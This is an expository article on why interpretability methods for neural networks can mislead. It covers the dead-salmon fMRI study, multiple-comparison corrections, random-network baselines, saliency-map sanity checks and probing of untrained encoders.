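# Statistical fragility of neural-network explanations: random-network baselines and non-identifiable causal queries

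## The dead salmon experiment and its parallel in neural networks

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their outputs. Several of their methods return sensible-looking explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gathered these cases and compared them with a well-known episode in brain imaging. They proposed that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against rival explanations.

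A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous one, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. The numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input are its activations. Before training, software sets the weights to random values, which is called random initialization. Training then slightly adjusts the weights, over many examples, to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. A randomly initialized network has its full architecture and computes activations for every input, but it has not yet been trained for any task.

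Researchers explain neural networks in several ways. A saliency map scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the output. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces a given behavior. Researchers check circuits by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero or another uninformative value and seeing what changes. In causal alignment, they start with a predefined algorithm, look for places in the network that might hold its intermediate values, and test the match by swapping activations between inputs.

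### A fish in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neuron activity. Its smallest unit is the voxel, a block of tissue often a few millimeters on each side. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis calculated that a voxel holds around 5.5 million neurons, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. A full scan contains roughly 130,000 voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate statistical test on each.

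In the conference poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe putting one dead, mature Atlantic salmon through such a scan. They showed it photographs of humans in emotionally charged social situations and asked it to determine what emotion the person in each photograph must have been feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. A fuller journal article with the same title followed. The poster reports 15 photographs and 5.5 minutes of scanning, while the article reports 48 photographs and 5.8 minutes, but both compare the signal in each voxel during the photographs with the signal during rest.

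The researchers used an ordinary significance test to decide which voxels had responded. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that a voxel's signal has nothing to do with the photographs. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so a small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. But the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Because the salmon was dead, that probability was 1 for every voxel, regardless of the p-value.

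Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001, much stricter than the customary 0.05, and required at least three adjacent voxels. According to the poster, 16 of the 8,064 voxels in the search volume were significant, with a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters inside the brain cavity. The article also reports a smaller cluster in the spinal column. When they repeated the comparison with two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant under either correction, even after they relaxed the corrected thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25.

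The abstract of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the original result as brain regions "predictive of social emotions". This slightly overstates the spurious finding, though the lesson does not depend on it. The experiment compared only photographs with rest, not one emotion with another.

### The arithmetic of many tests

Suppose that someone runs 100 independent tests, each at the 0.05 level, and that nothing real is going on in any of them. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so on average five will come out significant. The chance that all 100 stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 0.006. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

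1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4%. A researcher who looks only at the significant results will nearly always have something to look at.

A stricter threshold reduces the problem without removing it. At p < 0.001, a search through 8,064 voxels should produce about eight false positives, and if the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 99.9%. The salmon scan produced 16, and dependence between voxels could explain the excess. Neighboring voxels share noise, and the analysis also blurred the images with an 8-millimeter filter. This dependence doesn't change the expected count, but it makes false positives cluster, so the count varies widely from scan to scan. Bennett and colleagues also didn't correct for the similarity of successive images in time, which tends to make individual p-values too small.

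The clumping also matters because many brain researchers at the time relied on a minimum cluster size to guard against false positives, assuming that noise would be scattered. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of p < 0.005 with a ten-voxel minimum produced significant clusters in pure noise almost every time.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for the number of tests, divides the significance threshold by that number, so for 8,064 voxels, 0.05 becomes about 0.000006. This controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of getting even one false positive. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when neighboring tests are correlated, so for the salmon Bennett and colleagues controlled the same error rate with a method that estimates how smooth the image is. They also used a correction that controls the false discovery rate, the expected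 share of false positives among the reported results. This correction is more lenient and misses fewer real effects.

Correction for multiple comparisons was not new in 2009, and all the major software packages offered it, but researchers didn't always use it. Bennett and colleagues found corrections in 193 of 260 fMRI articles (74%) published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, in 15 of 25 (60%) in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* that year, and in 9 of 42 posters at one conference session. Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025) reports that the share of articles reporting no correction had fallen from 25–40% to 10% by 2012, when the salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, but acknowledges that the timing could be a coincidence.

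### A language model with random weights

Méloux and colleagues ran a neural-network version of the salmon experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and one of the most closely studied. They kept BERT's architecture but set its weights to random numbers. They then gave it 300 sentences from IMDb, a standard dataset of film reviews labeled positive or negative, and looked for sentiment in the activations.

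In the first of two analyses, they summarized each layer's activations by their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. For each component in each layer, they tested whether a sentence's position along that direction correlated with its label. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05, without correction for multiple comparisons. A careless reader could take each of these as a place where the network represents sentiment.

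The same problem arises here as in the salmon experiment. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, so searching through, say, ten components per layer would mean 120 tests and, at a 5% threshold, about six false positives from noise alone. Méloux and colleagues say they do not expect the correlations to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Interpretability researchers could borrow that remedy from brain imaging, but it would not solve the whole problem.

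In the second analysis, a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment with "nontrivial accuracy", meaning better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss because correcting for multiple tests does not reliably remove results like it. Suppose a probe classifies 180 of 300 new sentences correctly, when random guessing would get about 150. The probability of doing that well by chance is roughly 0.0003, still well below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of about 0.004 for 12 layers.

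The result stands because it reflects real differences in the activations, not chance. Different words enter a random network as different lists of numbers, and the random layers mix those numbers without erasing the differences. A review containing "dreadful" therefore produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe trained on enough labels can detect the difference. The null hypothesis that the activations have nothing to do with sentiment is false, so the test correctly rejects it. The mistake is to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment, when only the probe has learned anything.

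In this respect the salmon was the easier case, because the photographs left no usable trace in its brain and anything in the scan that matched them was noise. The random network receives the full sentences, and its activations carry information about them, so guessing is the wrong baseline for it.

A better comparison is the random-network baseline, which runs the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The random network is one kind of null model, a system built to lack the mechanism under study, and it shows what a method returns when there is nothing to find. A probe on a trained network may beat guessing by a wide margin but beat the random-network baseline by little, if at all. Only the margin over the baseline reflects what training added. Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal significance test by repeating the analysis on many randomized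 networks and ranking the real result among the results from those networks.

Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues made a similar comparison in a brain study described by Science News. They found 13 brain regions in which men and women differed during a language task. They then repeated the analysis with men and women mixed together in each group, so that any difference between the groups could only reflect noise or unknown factors. This time they found 14 regions, and without that comparison the original 13 would have looked like a respectable finding.

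### Estimates, and questions without a single answer

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate, from the estimator, the procedure used to estimate it. If the estimand is the average height of all adults in a city, the estimator could be measuring 200 adults picked at random and averaging their heights. The result is an estimate, and another 200 adults would give a slightly different one. Likewise, a probe's score on 300 sentences estimates its accuracy on all sentences of that kind.

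The random BERT shows why this vocabulary is useful. The accuracy with which a linear probe can read sentiment off these activations is a different estimand from the amount that training added to that accuracy. A score of 60% might be a very good estimate of the first without being an estimate of the second at all.

More data usually brings an estimate closer to its estimand. There are questions, though, for which no amount of data of a given kind will do. Suppose that a machine takes a number x and returns

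y = (a + b)x,

where a and b are fixed numbers hidden inside it. Feed in 1 and it returns 5; feed in 2 and it returns 10. The sum a + b must be 5. But a could be 2 and b could be 3, or a could be 0 and b 5, or a could be −10 and b 15. All of these fit perfectly, and they will go on fitting after a million more inputs, because every input bears only on the sum. Statisticians call a question identifiable when the possible evidence, however plentiful, singles out one answer. Here the sum is identifiable and its two parts are not. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering*, a beginner's guide, uses almost the same sum and sets beside it an intermediate case, y = 2a², where the measured output narrows a down to two candidates, one positive and one negative.

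The sum a + b is enough to predict the machine's output, but not to predict what happens when somebody disconnects the part that holds a. An experimenter who can open the machine can set a to zero, which makes the output bx, and then work out b. Interpretability researchers can run this kind of experiment because they can change any number in a network, which nobody can do with a living brain. Méloux and colleagues argue that the field's most common questions are nevertheless not identifiable as researchers now pose them, so several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well and a method returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

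Non-identifiability is a separate problem from the false positives in the dead salmon experiment. It can occur in a fully trained network, even with unlimited data and flawless statistics, and neither correcting for multiple tests nor using a random-network baseline will fix it.

### What counts as a dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues reserve the term "dead-salmon artifact" for an explanation that a full analysis produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Because the mechanism is known to be absent, researchers can call the explanation wrong without first settling how the system really works.

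Many misleading explanations concern systems that do have a mechanism, and there are plenty of examples in brain imaging of living subjects. Science News reports that Edward Vul and colleagues faulted 28 of 53 fMRI papers for non-independent analyses. In one form of this error, researchers select the voxels that respond most strongly and then use those same voxels to measure the strength of the response. The response may be real, but the estimate of its strength is inflated, and Bennett and colleagues note that correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix this. Another error is inferring a mental state from an active region. The insula, a structure deep in the brain, is active when people judge fairness, but also when they feel pain or taste something, so its activity alone does not show that anyone is thinking about fairness.

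Similar problems occur in trained networks. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on individual neurons in BERT whose activations can spuriously appear to encode a concept, and studies in which language models gave plausible reasons for answers they had reached in some other way. In these cases a mechanism exists, but the explanation misdescribes it. A method could find nothing in random networks and still make this error on trained ones.

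If a method gives the same kind of explanation for a trained network and a random one, its explanation of the trained network may still be true. Similarly, a medical test that comes out positive for everybody gives a doctor no information about whether a patient is ill, but the patient may still be ill.

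## Saliency maps that look the same after the network is randomized

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied the random-network baseline to popular methods for explaining image classifiers. Some methods produced almost identical saliency maps for the trained network and the random one.

### Gradients and guided backpropagation

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "dog" or "corn". Let S(x) be the score for one class. The simplest saliency map is the gradient,

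E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which holds one number per pixel. That number is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel grew slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, working from the output back to the pixels one layer at a time. Most layers in these networks end with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On the way back, the gradient passes through a ReLU whose input was positive and stops at one whose input was negative, because a tiny change there has no effect on the output.

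The gradient of a deep network tends to look noisy. Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures by changing how gradients pass back through ReLUs. Let R be the gradient value arriving at a ReLU from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on whenever the ReLU was active. Guided backpropagation also requires R to be positive, and otherwise passes on zero. The resulting picture is no longer the derivative of the score, and the change does not guarantee a better explanation.

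Adebayo and colleagues tested several other methods. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. GradCAM produces a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that heat map by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

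### Randomizing weights and shuffling labels

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on labeled photographs from ImageNet. The others were small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of the layer nearest the output and recomputed the saliency map, then did the same with the next layer down, and so on until every layer was random. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. They also randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

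Another of their tests left the weights alone and changed the training data. They shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images it did no better than guessing. If a map stays the same after this treatment, it cannot be explaining the relationship between images and their correct labels. (Researchers who study probes use a similar device, the control task, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels.)

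To compare maps, they used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels
- the same correlation after dropping the minus signs, so that strongly negative pixels count as important
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- a correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each patch

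To see what these measures return for two unrelated pictures, they also compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and GradCAM maps but not the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps, on any of the architectures or datasets, however much of the network was random. For example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

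The results for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and three of the four measures reflected this. The fourth, signed rank correlation, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Shuffling the labels similarly changed many signs but left the digit easy to recognize. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the researchers behind integrated gradients, had already objected in 2018 that their method passes if the signs are kept. These results support their objection, but many published maps show only the strength of each pixel, so a viewer cannot see the signs.

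### How a random network draws the object

For methods that multiply by the input, saliency maps look the same after the network is randomized because the product keeps the structure of the input. In a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0 and the strokes are close to 1. Multiplying each pixel by a random number leaves the background at 0 and gives the strokes random positive and negative values. The absolute values form a slightly grainy picture of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers and found that the structure of the input dominated the product, especially in images that were mostly black.

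The same arithmetic explains the split result. In a linear model, S(x) = w·x, the gradient is the weight vector w for every image. If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, while gradient-times-input is a noisy copy of the image. When the weights change, the strengths in that copy still follow the image, but the signs change because they come from w.

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so something else must be reproducing the picture. Adebayo and colleagues worked out a simplified case, a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

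Σ a·w,

a sum over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel, where w is the filter weight that falls on it and a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. Inside an evenly colored region, all nine ReLUs agree, so every pixel has the same gradient, either the sum of all nine weights or zero. At a boundary some ReLUs are active and others are not, and the gradient takes a different value. The boundary therefore shows up in the map for almost any filter, trained or random.

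Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that this might carry over to deep networks. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyzed guided backpropagation and concluded that it essentially recovers part of the image, unrelated to the network's decision. Some of the saliency maps also looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no network or training. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most.

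This makes judging a map by eye unreliable. Most people would expect a bird classifier to look at the bird's outline, so a method that traces outlines will seem to confirm that expectation.

### Objections about the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map should depend on the network but doubt that Adebayo and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation is independent of it. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network could reasonably highlight it too. Similar maps are then no evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centered object, may cause the same problem. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare the maps.

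Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not single out. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. They then added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

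A harder version placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network trained to about 77% accuracy produced a guided backpropagation map that covered only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures.

So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, and the claim that it is independent of the model is too strong. The evidence consists mostly of example maps, but in these tasks the correct answer is known and the differences are large. For an ordinary photograph of a single object, though, a trained network's guided backpropagation map can still look like a random network's, and the viewer cannot tell how much of the map reflects training. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the check may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods, since both the plain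 gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on suitably chosen tasks.

### Objections about the measurement

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between randomization tests and occlusion tests. In an occlusion test, researchers blur the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measure how far the network's score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, although it does worse on the randomization test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the output score among the units of each layer, layer by layer down to the pixels, also did substantially better than those three methods on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is not a perfect standard, because blurred patches make an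 image unlike those the network was trained on. But occlusion tests the trained network, which is the one people want to understand.

They traced part of the conflict to the similarity measures. The formula for SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that printed fresh noise for every network would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the check. The comparison with noise that Adebayo and colleagues ran shows this in numbers, though they ran it for a different reason. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its noisiness.

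Binder and colleagues also argued that randomizing layers from the top down leaves much of the network's behavior in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the higher layers receive no information about it, so even an accurate map should leave the grass blank after the higher layers are randomized. In one experiment, they randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, and the LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish and a flagstick and left the grass and the surface of a lake unmarked. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

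Large activations also tend to persist after randomization. Suppose a unit in a random layer receives two groups with the same number of inputs, one at least ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues prove that the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive response than the strong group. Bright, busy regions of the image therefore usually still dominate the output when the weights are random.

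These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps looked the same even after the cascade had randomized every layer. Any remaining similarity must come from the image and the architecture. The map may describe the random network correctly, but it gives no information about training. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization changes a map at all.

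### A repaired version of the check

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked with Binder, proposed two repairs. One of them, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces noise by making small random changes to the image, usually 50 times, and averaging the resulting maps before comparing them. It also randomizes the network from the bottom layer upward. With averaging, gradient-based methods did worse, as the noise argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, a network with skip connections, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

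Efficient MPRT does without similarity altogether. It sorts the values in a map into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of pixels in each bin. A map in which nearly all pixels have about the same value has low entropy, and one whose values are spread evenly over the bins has high entropy. The score is the relative increase after all the weights become random,

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained,

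so an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network's output is more disordered, and that a map which follows the network should become more disordered too.

Changing the measure reversed one of the best-known results. Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. No method ranked first on every dataset. Hedström and colleagues also included a method that assigns random scores and should therefore rank last. It usually ranked lower than under the original check, but in some settings it still narrowly beat GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

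They then scored each version of the check from 0 to 1 on how consistently it behaves under small and large disturbances. One of the new versions had the highest average in all 16 comparisons, but some margins were tiny, and all three versions averaged between 0.52 and 0.74. The repairs improve the check, but it is still not reliable enough to settle which method is best.

Hedström and colleagues count all ten real methods as passing the yes-or-no test because each method's maps changed at least somewhat under randomization. These include guided backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change in its maps. Whether it passes depends on how large a change counts, and neither paper gives a principled threshold. Comparing a map with maps from many randomized copies of the network could supply one as a p-value.

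### Use since 2025

Researchers now run the randomization check routinely, often reporting it in a single paragraph, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it among the measures of fidelity. The strength of the evidence varies widely. *LAYER* (2025), a medical-imaging study of low back pain, reports a significant drop in average saliency after randomization and concludes that its explanations rely on learned weights. This is weak evidence, because a random network could give smaller scores everywhere and leave the pattern unchanged. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) makes a better comparison. Its maps look like the output of an edge detector, so it tests whether the method is only detecting edges by rerunning it on fully randomized networks for 100 ImageNet images. The regions selected before and after randomization overlapped by only about 4% of their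 combined area.

The result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in importance maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomization, which alone would indicate a clear failure, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Suppose a map scores three patches 10, 11 and 9, and after randomization the scores are 10, 9 and 11. The cosine similarity is about 0.99, although the order of importance has completely reversed. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with only positive values because, as vectors, they point in nearly the same direction whatever their details.

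Researchers have acted on these objections to different degrees. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the shortcomings of top-down randomization and uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic. It randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and finds that explanations from one of its own methods barely change, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. Because the lower layers remain trained, the learned features may have survived in the way Binder and colleagues described. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes the whole network and drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but keeps Spearman correlation, which noise also drives to zero. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scores explanations by one minus the absolute correlation after randomizing ten layers, so pure noise would get a perfect score.

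*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network with integrated gradients, has a more informative design. It uses five randomized networks instead of one and compares both the trained and the randomized networks' explanations with the input. If a randomized network's map resembles the input as closely as it resembles the trained network's map, the input is a likely source of the similarity between the two maps.

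### What a pass or a failure establishes

If a saliency map clearly looks the same after the network is fully randomized, then for the images and task tested, the map does not noticeably depend on what the network learned. Such a map cannot help anyone find a mistake in the network's training, however sensible it looks. The main advantage of this check is that researchers can run it without knowing what a correct map would look like.

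Passing the weight and label checks establishes much less than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting these methods, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. A random noise generator is an extreme example. Sensitivity to the weights also does not make a saliency map robust to changes in the image. Méloux and colleagues cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who constructed images for which the saliency map changed arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same. The weights do not change, so a check that varies only the weights cannot detect the problem. Méloux and colleagues treat the original and altered maps as two explanations that fit the network's output equally well but differ greatly in content.

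## Probes that succeed on untrained networks

A probe returns a score, so researchers can compare a trained network with a random one by subtracting one score from the other. This is less subjective than judging whether two saliency maps look alike. The difference in scores is often surprisingly small, and researchers have argued for years about what to conclude from that.

### What a probe's score measures

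To train a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights, record its activations for labeled sentences and fit the probe to them. They then score the probe on new sentences. In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built ten such tests, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. In one, the probe has to tell whether a sentence's main verb is in the past or present tense. Half the sentences are in each tense, so guessing scores 50%. No main verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe can't succeed by memorizing verbs.

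A probe's score depends on the type of classifier and the number of labeled examples as well as the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers and can learn more complicated rules. A score of 90% means that this type of classifier, given this much data, can predict the label correctly 90% of the time.

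### Scores on random encoders

Conneau and colleagues tested several networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers, including versions with random weights. One was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and updates its activations at each step. Probes for tense scored 89.2% on the random LSTM and 89.5% on the same network trained to translate English into French. For detecting whether someone had replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one, as in "if it was real or a spoonful", the scores were 73.3% and 73.2%. For identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, the random network scored 88.8% and the translation network 58.3%. Training helped on other tests, such as identifying the sentence's top-level grammatical structure, where it raised accuracy from 71.8% to 81.9%.

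These networks were only partly random, because their inputs were word vectors already trained on large amounts of text. Averaging the word vectors, with no network, scored 89.1% on tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so almost any verb indicates the answer. The result for replaced words is harder to explain, since averaging scored only 54.2%. Conneau and colleagues suspected that something in the architecture helps, but did not identify it.

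In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomized the word vectors as well. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, and its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels for the word's role in the structure of the sentence. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag gave an accuracy of 89.9% for parts of speech and 71.6% for supertags. Probes on the random LSTM reached about 94% and 85%, and probes on the best trained language model reached 97% and 93%.

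Zhang and Bowman then trained the probes on only 1% of the labeled sentences. Part-of-speech accuracy for the random LSTM's better layer fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% that the most-frequent-tag rule now achieved, while the best language model still reached 94.8%. They suspected that the random activations let a probe recognize a word and its neighbors, and that with enough labels the probe memorizes which combinations go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to name a neighboring word. Probes on the random networks did this better than probes on any trained network, so better access to the words cannot explain the trained networks' advantage in tagging.

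A probe with a more restricted form leaves a larger gap. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. Their probe learns one matrix B and computes a squared distance between words i and j,

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²,

where h_i is the activation vector for word i. Training adjusts B until the distances match the number of links between the words in the tree. Joining the closest words then gives a predicted tree. BERT's best layer got 82.5% of the links right, and the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model built from LSTMs, got 77.0%. A random LSTM layer on top of ELMo's learned word vectors got 59.8%. But linking every word to the next one, with no network at all, already gets 48.9%, and the random layer's trees were mostly such chains with simple deviations.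 BERT's lead of almost 23 points over the random layer is therefore much better evidence of learned syntax than a lead of three points in tagging.

### Why a random network keeps its input

A small example shows how a sentiment word can stay readable in a random network, as it did in the random BERT. Suppose that a layer has three outputs and that its random weights assign three numbers to each word:

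- film: (2, −1, 1)
- superb: (1, 3, 0)
- tedious: (−1, 1, 2)

The layer adds up the words it receives, so "superb film" becomes (3, 2, 1) and "tedious film" becomes (1, 0, 3). A linear probe trained on labeled reviews could learn to compute

3 × first + 2 × second − 4 × third.

This gives 9 for "superb film", −9 for "tedious film" and 0 for "film" alone.

This example has as many outputs as words. A real vocabulary is much larger than a layer, so a probe cannot recover every word exactly, but random mixing approximately preserves the distances between inputs when there are many outputs. Let R be a matrix with k rows whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For any vector x, the average value of ‖Rx‖² is exactly ‖x‖², and its typical relative error is √(2/k), or about 4.5% with 1,000 outputs. If x is the difference between two inputs, this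 means the squared distance between them usually changes by only a few percent. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of outputs needed to approximately preserve all the distances among n points grows only with the logarithm of n.

An untrained network mostly preserves the distances between its inputs, such as word vectors, so anything that correlates with the words, such as sentiment, tense or topic, stays readable. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU distort these distances but seldom erase the differences between inputs completely. A random LSTM also keeps some information about word order, because it multiplies earlier words by its random matrix more often than later ones. Engineers have long exploited this in reservoir computing, which Zhang and Bowman cite as a precedent. They leave a random recurrent network fixed and train only a classifier on its activations, for tasks such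 as speech recognition.

### Random labels as a control

A random-network baseline changes the network and keeps the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network and changed the task. For every word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Love" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as

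selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their results for the first layer of ELMo show how little plain accuracy distinguishes one probe from another:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the meaningless ones, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not help, but shrinking the hidden layer did, while barely reducing accuracy.

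Hewitt and Liang also computed the selectivity of a random network. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a random LSTM layer over the same word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random one. They concluded that the probe relies less on word identity when it reads the trained layer and, by elimination, must be using something that ELMo learned. Nearly all of the gap in selectivity comes from the control task, on which the probe scored about 10 points lower with the trained layer.

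The figure of 20.6 also shows that selectivity can mislead when read on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says that high selectivity indicates that a network's activations genuinely encode the property. If "encode" means that the network learned the property, this is too strong, because a layer with random weights can also have high selectivity. Low selectivity, in turn, is not always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had shown it to be the most selective of those compared. The paper's explanation is that the activations can themselves make the control task easier, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

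A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that only position remained informative. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control. The average margins were 0.284 and 0.263 in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

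### Whether the information is there, and how easy it is to extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea of holding probes back. If probing asks how much information activations R carry about a label T, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

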